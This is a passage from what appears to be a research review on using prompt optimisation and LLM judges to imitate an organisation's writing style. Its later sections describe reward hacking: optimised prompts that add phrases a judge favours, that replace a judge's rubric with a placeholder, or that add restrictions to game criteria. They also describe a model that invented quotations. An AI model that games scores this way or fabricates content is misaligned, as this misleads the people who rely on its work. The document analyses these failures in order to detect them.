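Both approaches missed some obvious habits. One blogger regularly quoted religious poems and named the poet, but the model didn't quote a real poem with either approach. With the profile, it wrote about finding an anonymous poem in an old prayer book. With samples, it wrote vague reflections on how beautiful poems can be.

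Patel and colleagues got a clearer result in favour of samples. Their method, SP-Refine, drafts from samples and then revises with a profile. Across three models and three kinds of writing, it beat a standard samples-only method in 25 of 27 comparisons, by 10.2% on average. Writing from the profile alone did worse in all 27. These comparisons used ROUGE and METEOR, which reward shared words, so the samples may have helped partly by supplying the author's usual vocabulary, which a style profile would normally leave out.

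### Using rules and samples together

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE's learned rules, writing samples, and the two combined. The table gives the average scores for four models, on the same 0 to 100 scale as the earlier PROSE results.

| What the model received | Summaries | Emails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE's rules | 71 | 75 | 73 |
| Samples | 87 | 80 | 84 |
| Both | 87 | 90 | 88 |

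Adding rules to samples helped with emails but not with summaries. The widely quoted gain of up to 9% over samples alone comes from GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, averaged over both tasks. GPT-4o was also the only model for which rules alone matched samples (1.35 and 1.32 on the judge's original scale from −2 to 2). Stronger models may be better at writing and following rules, but four models are too few to be sure.

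Samples worked best when the user wanted a distinctive overall form, such as that of a tweet, which PROSE had trouble describing in rules. Rules worked best for tone, as when a user wanted "sharply critical" reviews, perhaps because a few harsh sample reviews could reflect bad papers rather than the user's preference.

The 16 people in the human test also preferred the combination to samples alone 69.4% of the time. The test covered only 20 pairs of texts, from four simulated users.

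The council could run its own comparison by testing the seed prompt with rules, with five approved summaries, and with both. It should choose the summaries from the training set, because a summary that appears in the prompt isn't a fair validation text.

### Descriptions and real posts from students

In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared written descriptions of a style with real examples of it. They wanted to rewrite students' forum posts so that researchers could share them with less risk of revealing who wrote them. Their program, SEAMS, groups posts by style and has the model Qwen2.5 72B rewrite each post using notes on its content and structure, along with real posts from the same group.

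Another version replaced the real posts with a two-sentence description of the group. The first sentence described what the group had in common with student posts in general, and the second described what set it apart. The table shows the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between the rewritten posts and the originals, measured with a style embedding that was not used in the rewriting.

| Style information | University forum | Stanford online courses | Stack Exchange |
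|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to sound like a student forum post | 7.9 | 38.1 | 67.2 |
| Two-sentence description of the group | 25.7 | 25.3 | 64.5 |
| 20 real posts from the group | 83.3 | 49.5 | 71.6 |

On two of the three datasets, the description did worse than the general instruction. It may have exaggerated whatever made each group unusual. In the university forum, posts from the same group were originally 5.5 points more similar to each other than to posts from other groups. After rewriting with descriptions, the gap grew to 13.2 points.

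The loss of style also made the rewritten posts less useful as training data. Li and colleagues trained a program to estimate students' confusion from the Stanford posts. It did 9.3 points worse when trained on posts rewritten from descriptions than on the originals, but only 0.3 points worse with SEAMS. Students often express confusion through their tone, which the descriptions evidently failed to preserve.

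But the real posts had an unfair advantage. For each post, the program selected the 20 posts in the group closest to it in style, while every post in the group shared the same two-sentence description. A detailed list of rules could have done much better than that description. Human judges also saw a smaller difference than the embedding measured. When 24 students compared the rewrites of university posts, they favoured SEAMS over the description-based version 66.5% of the time and often disagreed with one another.

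SEAMS itself depends on prompt optimisation. MIPROv2 proposed ten instructions for using the real posts, and Li and colleagues kept the one that worked best on 100 validation posts. An optimiser can therefore be useful even if most of the information about style comes from samples, because it can search for the best instruction for using them.

### How fine-tuning compares

Fine-tuning can work with very little text. In Cho and colleagues' tests, DITTO trained Mistral 7B on seven texts per author and beat the real students 25% of the time. GPT-4o, a much more capable model, beat them 21% of the time when given samples. For journalists, GPT-4o did better, with 25.5% to DITTO's 10%. Since the two methods used different models, these results don't show which method would do better with the same model.

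The most impressive imitations of novelists, described in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), came from fine-tuning GPT-4o separately for 30 living authors. Each training example paired a description of a passage's content with the passage itself, so the model learned to turn content into the author's prose. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as many tokens as prompting with samples.

Fine-tuning may also remove the traits that make expert readers dislike machine prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, experts' ratings of quality and of faithfulness to the author's style had a correlation of 0.64 for prompted texts but only 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. For general readers, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. The study's explanation is that clichés and overwritten passages lowered both of the experts' ratings for the prompted texts, and that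 experts could judge the two qualities separately once those faults were gone. The experts' correlation could also have fallen because the fine-tuned texts were all fairly close to the author's style, which would leave less variation in the style ratings.

Sawant also thinks that matching an individual's style will probably require training. This is a reasonable guess, but Sawant didn't test any fine-tuned models.

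*Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a cheaper approach that might suit the council. For each user, its system, InMyStyle, trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Other language models first rewrite the user's paragraphs in typical machine prose, and the adapter learns to turn these versions back into the originals. If three models each rewrote its 20 training summaries, the council would have 60 training pairs but still only 20 examples of its own style. An editor could then pass any draft through the adapted model without adding rules or samples, and the documents would never leave the office's computers.

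One danger is that a fine-tuned model may memorise facts along with the style. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, try to prevent this by training two adapters. The first learns from plain statements of what the author's texts say, which helps the program find the directions in the model's internal activations that carry the most content. If the columns of *V* are these directions and *x* is a list of activations, the program replaces *x* with

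$$x' = (I - VV^{\top})\,x$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes the part of *x* that lies along the content directions. The second adapter then learns from the author's original texts using only what is left. In their experiments, this gave closer matches in style and less memorised text than other fine-tuning methods. It needs access to the model's internal activations, so the council could use it only with a model that it runs itself.

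## What do learned rules change in the text?

Reading a learned prompt gives an editor only a rough idea of how it will change the text. The model may not follow some of the rules, and others may change parts of the text that they don't mention.

### What kinds of rules do optimisers write?

Singhal and colleagues published several rewritten prompts for the instruction-following requests in IFEval-Hard. Many of the added rules affect style, although the requests did not involve matching one. The table groups some of these rules by what they control and adds invented rules of the same kind for the council.

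| Kind | Published rule | Similar rule for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "Output plain text only" | Write one paragraph with no heading. |
| Wording | "Avoid intensifiers and stacked descriptors" | Do not use "comprehensive" or "underscoring". |
| Structure | "End with 1 sentence that gives a concise takeaway" | Open with the decision. |
| Stance | "describe, don't evaluate" | Do not comment on the importance of the decision. |
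| Content | "Cover only key plot developments and character arcs" | If residents objected, say how many. |

A rule about one feature of a text can also change another. One request was for a poem about two people in a coffee shop, ending with a fixed line. TextGrad's prompt banned quotation marks and apostrophes around that line, then extended the ban to the whole poem, and so included an instruction to avoid contractions and possessives. Avoiding these would make the characters sound more formal.

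Four of the five published rules in the table come from a single prompt, for an essay about a television episode. The program checked only that the essay was under 300 words, but the rewritten prompt also banned words such as "Notably" and "Overall" and set the number of sentences for each part of the essay. Restrictions like these can be a way of gaming the criteria, and they also change the style when nobody has asked for that.

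The prompt that MIPROv2 proposed for SEAMS, the program that rewrites students' forum posts, has almost the opposite problem. It tells the model to "Adopt the same writing style, tone, and format as the exemplar posts", to cover every point and to follow a given structure, but it doesn't describe how students write. All the information about their style is in the sample posts.

### How long and repetitive do the prompts get?

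TextGrad's and PrefPO's prompts for the coffee-shop poem both worked every time, but TextGrad's is 4,002 characters long and PrefPO's is 350. TextGrad's prompt includes an instruction to check that the code of the last character is 63.

Across the 148 requests in IFEval-Hard, TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long. These averages include intermediate prompts from the search as well as the final ones. When Singhal and colleagues told PrefPO's optimiser model to make only minimal changes, its prompts averaged 2.2 times the original length. The share of requests for which all 20 attempts passed fell from 82.4% to 75.7%, though the margins of error overlap.

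MIPROv2's prompts for the reasoning tasks were the most repetitive, with 34% of the text counted as repetition, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO, based on repeated three-word sequences. MIPROv2 can put up to eight worked examples in a prompt, and these share some phrases, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of its rules are duplicates. TextGrad's poem prompt does contain duplicate rules, with several forbidding any text after the final question mark.

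Singhal and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and 16 people rate the IFEval-Hard prompts. The raters gave up to two points each for readability, a sensible amount of detail, and how easily someone could find and fix a faulty rule, for a maximum of six.

| Ratings | Original | PrefPO, minimal changes | PrefPO | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, all 148 requests | 5.50 | 5.26 | 5.16 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4.1, sample of 10 | – | – | 3.77 | 2.77 |
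| People, sample of 10 | – | – | 3.53 | 2.60 |

For readability alone, people gave PrefPO's prompts 1.43 out of 2 and TextGrad's 1.10. The raters worked at Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, but they didn't know which method had produced each prompt. They often disagreed (agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). PrefPO's scores are lower in the small sample because Singhal and colleagues chose the ten requests to cover the full range of GPT-4.1's ratings. I think the direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

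A prompt that is hard to maintain would be a problem for the council. The television prompt, for example, gives three length rules for the same essay: under 300 words, a target of 180 to 220, and a hard cap of 280. If the essays came out too short, an editor wouldn't know which number to change.

### Which rules do the work?

The most direct way to find out is to remove one rule at a time and run the prompt again. If *p* is the full prompt and *p*₋ᵢ is the same prompt without rule *i*, the rule's contribution is

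$$\Delta_i = \hat{S}(p, D_{\text{val}}) - \hat{S}(p_{-i}, D_{\text{val}})$$

A positive value means the rule raises the score. The council should use the same validation reports each time and generate several drafts of each, because drafts vary even with the same prompt. With 12 rules, ten reports and three drafts per report, this takes 390 rollouts, including those for the full prompt.

An editor should also read the drafts. If removing the rule "Do not comment on the importance of the decision" leaves the score unchanged, the comments may have returned without the judge detecting them, or the model may have left them out even without the rule. These cases call for different responses, and the score doesn't show which one occurred.

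Removing rules one at a time can be misleading if two rules have the same effect. The table gives invented scores for a prompt with two such rules.

| Rules in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| "Open with the decision" and "Do not write an introduction" | 0.70 |
| Only "Open with the decision" | 0.69 |
| Only "Do not write an introduction" | 0.68 |
| Neither | 0.50 |

Removing either rule costs at most 0.02, so an editor might conclude that both are useless. But deleting both would cost 0.20. The interaction between rules *a* and *b* is

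$$I_{ab} = S_{ab} - S_{a} - S_{b} + S_{\varnothing}$$

where the subscripts show which rules are in the prompt. Here it is 0.70 − 0.69 − 0.68 + 0.50 = −0.17. A value of zero would mean that the effects simply add up, while a negative value means that they overlap. A positive value means that each rule works better with the other. For example, "Give the cost in a sentence of its own" does little unless another rule gets the model to include the cost.

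Twelve rules make 66 pairs, which is a lot to test. It is easier to delete the least useful rule, measure all the others again, and repeat.

The results can also depend on the model. When Cho and colleagues skipped TICL's validation step, GPT-4o lost most of its gain, but Claude 3 Sonnet's win rate against the real students fell by only 0.5 points. An editor who changes the model should therefore repeat the test. The PROSE experiments showed that the order of the rules can matter too, so removing a rule from the middle of a list may change how the model treats the others.

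### Can a model follow all the rules at once?

A long prompt only works if the model can follow many instructions at once. IFEval gives some evidence of this ability, because a response counts as correct only if it satisfies every instruction in the request. GPT-4o did this for 81.3% of the 541 requests and GPT-5 for 93.5%. On IFEval-Hard, the subset of requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 82.4%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 77.0%.

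The examples that Singhal and colleagues give have only one to three requirements each, and a learned prompt can have many more. If a model follows each rule with probability *q*, and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all *n* rules is *qⁿ*. With 12 rules and *q* = 0.95, this is

$$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$$

so nearly half the summaries would break at least one rule. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and IFEval does not test the same request with more and more rules, so this is only an illustration. Current models may also do better than those from 2025. Still, the council should check how often its drafts follow each rule instead of assuming that a rule works because it is in the prompt.

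### Do the changes go deeper than wording?

Cho and colleagues compared how often GPT-4o used particular words and short phrases with TICL and with samples alone. With TICL, it used "so why" and "honestly" more often and formal connectives such as "additionally" and "therefore" less often. The phrases more common with TICL also scored as much easier to read on a standard formula, though the formula is designed for running text, not lists of phrases.

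Some of these differences may be due to chance. Those for "so why" and "honestly" only just reached the usual threshold for significance. About one phrase in 20 would reach it even if nothing had changed, and this kind of analysis tests many phrases. The drop in "additionally" is more convincing (*p* = 0.003).

The evidence is stronger for opinion phrases such as "believe" and "feel that", which the students often used, but it comes from comparing Claude 3 Sonnet with GPT-4o when both used TICL. Claude used more of these phrases, while GPT-4o more often used formal ones such as "crucial to". Because both models used TICL, the comparison doesn't show whether TICL made either of them use more opinion phrases.

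Cho and colleagues' sample texts show the changes more clearly. One student wrote about whether a school had invaded someone's privacy by acting on a MySpace post about a planned shooting. The student asked whether the school had harmed the person, then answered "No." With samples alone, GPT-4o wrote "I hold the firm belief" and "Hence". With TICL, it wrote much more casually, saying that expecting privacy was "a bit ironic, don't you think?" This is closer to the student's tone, but GPT-4o added its question to the end of a point it had already made, whereas the student used one to move the argument forward.

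Copying a habit can also produce false content. A journalist's article about oil in Chad quoted the foreign minister, and GPT-4o's version with TICL also quoted a minister. The task supplied only the article's first sentence, so the model presumably made up the quotation. It did the same with samples alone, so TICL didn't cause the problem. If the council's summaries often quote officers or mention objectors, the model might invent quotations or objectors for reports that contain neither.

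These are only two examples, and they can't show how often a model picks up a writer's deeper habits.

### Sounding human and keeping the meaning

A much larger study found that some traces of machine writing remain after the obvious ones are gone. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Eight of the models had 4 to 8 billion weights, and one had 70 billion. The models imitated 250 users on X, 492 on Reddit and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. They then trained a detector to tell the models' replies from human ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

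Each of the five set-ups tested kept everything from the one before. All five were designed by hand, so the results don't show what an optimiser would have found.

| Set-up | What it adds | Change in the detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A request for a short reply to the post | – |
| Persona | A description of the user, written by GPT-4o | Little change, or slightly higher |
| Examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
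| Retrieval | Relevant earlier posts by the user | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on users' replies | Lower for some models, higher for others |

When the models were given only a persona, the detector was right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. The best set-up for each model usually lowered this accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and sometimes by 15 to 20. Base models were generally the hardest to detect, with detector accuracy of 75% to 85% under their best set-ups. Fine-tuning helped instruction-tuned models more and often made base models easier to detect. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the small ones.

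The persona result fits the other evidence that samples convey a style better than a general description does. But a persona also covers the user's interests and usual topics, so it isn't quite the same as a list of style rules.

Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 replies to each post and selected one in two ways. In the first, a program counted features such as word length, punctuation and emojis, and picked the reply most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered the detector's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Overall, they conclude that detectors can still identify the replies 70% to 80% of the time.

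The second method picked the reply closest in meaning to what the user actually wrote. The table shows the median similarity in meaning on each platform, where 1 is a perfect match. The first row is for the persona set-up without selection.

| Reply selected | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most likely to pass as human | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
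| Closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The set-ups that were hardest to detect had also lost some similarity before any selection. On Reddit, for example, the median fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Pagan and colleagues conclude that the goals of sounding human and keeping the meaning compete.

I think their results support only the weaker conclusion that the two qualities seem mostly unrelated. The two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If the goals were opposed, the methods should agree less often than chance. Choosing replies for meaning also didn't generally make them easier to detect than making no selection. A search that rewards only one quality will therefore probably do little for the other. The study didn't test a combined score, but in the CriSPO experiments, optimising for one made summaries more faithful to their sources with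 almost no loss of similarity to the references.

The measure of meaning is also rather strict for this task, because people can reply to the same post in many sensible ways and the models often had to guess what the user would want to say. Council summaries can vary much less in content because the report determines most of it. This should make it easier for the council to notice when a more natural-sounding draft has changed the facts.

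The remaining differences help show whether the changes were superficial or deeper. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were among the best clues in the original replies, but after the changes, average word length became the most important clue on all three platforms. Importance is relative, so word length could have risen in the ranking just because the models had fixed the more obvious faults, not because their choice of words got worse.

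Emotion was harder to imitate. A score for toxic language still helped to distinguish the replies from human writing, and became more important on X and Reddit. Pagan and colleagues also compared the replies on 194 categories of topic and emotion. On X, the number of categories that commonly differed from human writing fell to seven, from about 15–20. Positive emotion still differed on X and Bluesky, as did negative emotion on Reddit. The council's summaries contain little emotion, but they have a consistent attitude to the decisions they describe, which could be just as hard to reproduce.

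### Why the drafts can become too similar

Li and colleagues decided not to refine the prompt they had chosen for SEAMS because they worried that repeated refinement would push every post toward the typical structure of a forum post. They didn't test whether this would happen.

Suppose half of the council's summaries have two sentences and half have six, and the score penalises the square of the difference in length between a draft and its reference. A prompt that produces two or six sentences at random is right half the time and wrong by four sentences the other half, so its average penalty is 8. A prompt that always produces four sentences is always wrong by two, so its average penalty is 4. The search would choose the second prompt, although the council never writes four-sentence summaries.

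More generally, if the lengths of the drafts *t* vary independently of the lengths of the references *r*, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-r)^2\big] = (\bar{t}-\bar{r})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The search can't change the variation in the references, Var(*r*). It can lower the other two terms by matching the average length and removing all variation from the drafts.

Style embeddings can have the same effect. If *e* is the embedding of a draft and *r*₁ to *rₙ* are those of the approved summaries, all scaled to length 1, the average cosine similarity is

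$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e \cdot r_i = e \cdot \bar{r}$$

This score is highest when the draft's vector points in the same direction as the average summary vector, *r̄*. Comparing each draft with summaries of other reports helps avoid rewarding shared topics, but it also gives every draft almost the same target.

Li and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how much rewritten posts that shared one description overlapped with one another. A higher score means less variety.

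| Style information | University forum | Stanford online courses | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to sound like a student forum post | 23.5 | 20.5 | 19.0 |
| Two-sentence description of the group | 27.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| 20 real posts from the group | 19.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |

The description produced the least variety on all three datasets, but the vocabulary within each post was slightly more varied than in real posts. An editor who checked the posts one at a time could therefore miss the lack of variety across them.

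Preferring a typical draft isn't always harmful. For each post, SEAMS generates five versions and picks the one closest to their average style. On the university forum, this matched the originals better than picking at random did, and Self-BLEU was almost the same (19.8 and 20.0). Each post's versions were compared only with their own average, so the selection didn't pull different posts toward a single target.

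The council can check for lost variety by comparing its drafts with one another. For *n* drafts, the average similarity between pairs is

$$V = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_j)$$

The council should calculate the same similarity score for the approved summaries of the same reports. If the drafts score 0.75 and the approved summaries score 0.60, the drafts are too much alike. Telling the model to vary its style would probably lower the score, but it could also add variation that the council doesn't want. It would be better to work out why the approved summaries differ from one another. If the long ones are all about contested decisions, for example, the prompt could ask for two sentences on routine decisions and six on contested ones.

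## How can the search serve the score instead of the style?

Maximising a score can make drafts too similar. A search can also find prompts that raise the score without improving the style, because it keeps prompts that score well even when the judge's scores are wrong.

### Intended quality and proxy score

Let *R(x, t)* be how well a draft *t* of report *x* really matches the council's style, and let *R̂(x, t)* be the score that the judge gives it. Averaging over all the reports that the office might summarise gives a prompt's intended quality, *J*, and its proxy score, *Ĵ*:

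$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[R(x, M(p,x))\big], \qquad \hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{R}(x, M(p,x))\big]$$

The sign of reward hacking is that *Ĵ* rises while *J* falls or stays the same. This is easy to miss because the program calculates only scores, so the office has to estimate *J* in some other way, such as by asking its editors.

Reward hacking is different from overfitting. If *Ŝ* is the average score on the validation texts, its distance from the intended quality has two parts:

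$$\hat{S} - J = (\hat{S} - \hat{J}) + (\hat{J} - J)$$

The difference between *Ŝ* and *Ĵ* tends to shrink as the validation set grows. The difference between *Ĵ* and *J* comes from the judge, so adding texts does not reduce it. If the council scores its 10 test summaries with the same judge, it may detect overfitting but not reward hacking.

A judge can also be wrong without misleading the search. If it scores every draft 0.2 too high, it still ranks the prompts correctly. Its errors mislead the search when they depend on something the prompt can change.

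Suppose the judge's score is 0.7 times the true style match, plus 0.3 if the phrase "members resolved" appears in the draft.

| Prompt | True style match (*J*) | Contains the phrase | Judge's score (*Ĵ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.5 | No | 0.35 |
| A: adds "Open with the decision" | 0.6 | No | 0.42 |
| B: adds "Use the phrase 'members resolved'" | 0.5 | Yes | 0.65 |

A is the better prompt, but the search keeps B. A prompt without the phrase would need a style match of 0.93 to score as well as B, while a prompt with the phrase would still beat A with a match of 0.2, by 0.44 to 0.42.

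The optimiser might later combine the two rules and score 0.72, so real improvement is still possible. But the phrase would probably stay in the prompt permanently, because removing it lowers the score by 0.3. It would then appear even in summaries of reports where nobody resolved anything.

### Failures in a production system

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes what went wrong during months of prompt optimisation for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In the compliance work, a model decided whether a contract clause broke a policy, quoted the relevant words and explained its decision. An LLM judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's.

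The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision at finding defects did not change.

Some of the original explanations may have deserved to pass, since Wahi also describes the judge rejecting a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The new vocabulary may therefore have partly made up for the judge's strictness. Either way, the higher pass rate did not mean the model had become better at its task.

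The number of cases is also unclear. Each compliance test had 9 to 19 cases. If both percentages come from one of these tests, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must have a different total, such as 12 out of 15. The increase is still far larger than the one-case difference Wahi typically saw when repeating a test.

Other failures came from the program around the judge. In an early prototype for rating code, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric in the judge's prompt with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the program filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program chose the broken prompt.

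In another case, a software bug labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The model correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. One approved summary filed with the wrong report could cause the same kind of error in the council's search.

These observations come from one model family and mostly from single runs. They are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how common they are. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) deliberately produced similar failures and found that optimising a flawed score generally increased hacking and lowered true quality.

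### Gamed criteria in PrefPO's tests

Singhal and colleagues checked whether the prompts that PrefPO and TextGrad wrote for IFEval-Hard gamed the criteria. They counted a prompt as gaming if it restricted the structure or format of the answer more than the task required. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A model that aims for 65 sentences is unlikely to write fewer than 50, so the prompt is more likely to pass, but it rules out a good answer of 55 sentences.

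GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of PrefPO's and 31% of those from PrefPO's minimal-change version. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts. One of these asked for startup ideas for developing regions and told the model to answer in English, a requirement the criteria did not mention.

If the judge wrongly flags 12.8% of acceptable prompts and catches all the others, the true rate for a method with flag rate *f* is

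$$\frac{f - 0.128}{1 - 0.128}$$

This gives about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But the judge had to check every line, and TextGrad's prompts were much longer than the originals, so the judge had more chances to flag something by mistake.

Nobody checked the flags by hand. The judge voted three times on each prompt and was unanimous for 83% of TextGrad's prompts and 91% of PrefPO's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the judge ran at temperature 0. That setting makes a model's answers nearly the same each time, so the judge would tend to repeat its mistakes. TextGrad probably games the criteria more often than PrefPO, but the exact percentages are unreliable. A flag also does not show that the prompt produced worse text.

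Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO does better because it revises only the losing prompt, which makes unnecessary restrictions less likely to build up. They did not test this explanation.

### Is prompt optimisation safer than training?

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to raise a score: training the model's weights, optimising its prompt, and generating several drafts and returning the highest-scoring one.

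How far a method moves the model from its original behaviour does not by itself determine how dangerous the method is. Wahi measures this distance with KL divergence, which is 0 if the model still produces each output as often as before and grows as the probabilities change. In a small example, three drafts are equally bad, but the judge wrongly gives one of them full marks.

| | True quality | Judge's score | Probability at the start | After a large move | After a small move |
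|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Draft 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Draft 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Distance from the start | – | – | 0 | 0.280 | 0.013 |
| Average score | – | – | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The large move covers about 20 times the distance of the small one, but it makes the overrated draft less common. The small move makes that draft more common, so the judge overestimates quality by more. A method limited to small moves can therefore be more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes than one that allows large moves, depending on where those mistakes are.

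If one method can produce everything that another can, the score can overestimate the first method's style match by at least as much in the worst case. But the first method may not find that worst case, and a prompt optimiser with fewer options might find an exploit that training misses.

Wahi also worked through an example with five invented outputs, using simple formulas in place of the three methods. True quality started at 0.31. When the judge overrated rare, poor outputs, selecting from a moderate number of samples raised true quality to 0.68, but selecting from thousands lowered it to about 0.10. The formula for prompts, which allowed only a limited change, raised it to 0.60.

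When the judge instead overrated a poor output that the model already produced half the time, the formula for prompts lowered true quality to 0.04 while the score rose to 0.87. This case is more relevant to the council, because a model's default voice is common from the start. If the judge overrates polished, generic prose, an instruction as short as "write professionally" could raise the score without improving the writing. The formulas are not realistic models of training or prompting, so they show only that the score can rise while quality falls.

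### What could go wrong with style?

Most of the evidence comes from judges, imitations and authorship programs, not from prompt optimisers learning a style. The table separates what researchers have observed from what is still an inference.

| Problem | Observed | Inferred for a style search |
|---|---|---|
| Judges favour their own model family | Yes, in some other tasks | The search keeps the family's default voice |
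| Judges favour length | Yes, in other tasks | Drafts become longer than the house style |
| Caricature | No direct test | The search overuses noticeable habits |
| Copying from references | Yes, in imitations | The search favours prompts that encourage copying |
| Topic mistaken for style | Yes, in authorship programs | The search adds topical words instead of style |

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every LLM judge ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, although that comparison included their own answers. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges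 were. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that simple comparisons can mistake quality for bias, because a family's answers may really be better.

A model's preference for its own output may depend largely on wording. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When the judges did not know who had made each choice, their preference for their own choices disappeared.

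If one task model writes all the council's drafts, a judge that gives a fixed bonus to that model's family would still rank the prompts in the same order. But a rule that removes the model's default voice might also remove the bonus, so the search could reject the rules the council most needs. A judge from another family would reduce this risk, though it may also favour generic prose.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists length bias among the known forms of reward hacking. The approved Mill Lane summary has 29 words and the model's first draft has 51, so a judge that favours longer texts would push the search away from the approved length. The council can easily check for this by comparing the lengths of its drafts and the approved summaries.

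The search can caricature a style by overusing its habits. Suppose 12 of the council's 20 training summaries give the cost in a sentence of its own. If the judge awards a point for this habit, a prompt that produces it in all 20 drafts will outscore one that produces it in 12. In Sawant's study of bloggers, which comes closest to showing this effect, imitations written from a profile displayed more of the judge's chosen traits than the bloggers' real posts.

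Other evidence is less direct. *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) made an author's typical word sequences more likely while a model was writing, and at high settings the text sometimes fell into meaningless repetition. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes imitations by GPT-4o that were consistent with one another but distinguishable from the author's real texts. Either exaggerated habits or the model's own style could explain this. To check for caricature, the council should compare how often a habit appears in its drafts with how often it appears in the approved summaries, instead of rewarding every appearance.

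In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gemini copied some sentences with a few words changed. One reviewer wrote "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". A search for exact matches would miss this kind of copying.

A longer prompt with style guidance and a strong instruction not to copy had mixed results. Exact matches fell from 38 to 2 for Grok and from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro, but rose slightly for Claude, DeepSeek and GPT 5.2. Grok's imitations also moved further from the reviewers' styles. The new prompt differed from the old one in several ways, so the instruction not to copy may not have caused these changes.

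Style embeddings tend to learn topics, which *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) calls "topic confusion". A search for a prompt that matches a council's style could exploit this with a rule to mention traffic or planning. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) analysed 40,000 authors and found that a program did worse on Reddit communities it had not seen in training, although it still recognised a good deal of style.

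### Keeping a second measure out of the search

The council could choose prompts with an LLM judge and then check the winner with a style embedding. In the earlier example, a second measure that ignored "members resolved" would prefer A and reveal the problem with B. *AuthorMix* (2026), which imitates authors by combining sets of trained weights, takes this approach. Its developers trained a separate style embedding and did not use it to choose those weights or in the main evaluation.

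A second measure can share the first one's mistakes. For instance, copied phrases may raise both an LLM judge's score and an embedding similarity score. If the council keeps searching until both scores are high enough, it is optimising for both and needs a third measure.

Gains that hold on new texts still need to be checked with a new measure. Wahi hid 19 of 100 contract cases from the optimiser. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the other 81 cases and by 10.5 points on the hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of generalisation, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. The vocabulary trick could also have worked on the hidden cases, because the same judge would have marked them.

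Improving the judge is another option. For the code ratings, Wahi revised the judge's instructions four times, and the number of exact matches with the reference ratings fell from 25 to 23 out of 54. When the judge had to give its reasons before its rating instead of after, the number rose to 28. These differences are only a few cases in single runs, and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. Asking for the reasons first is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort.

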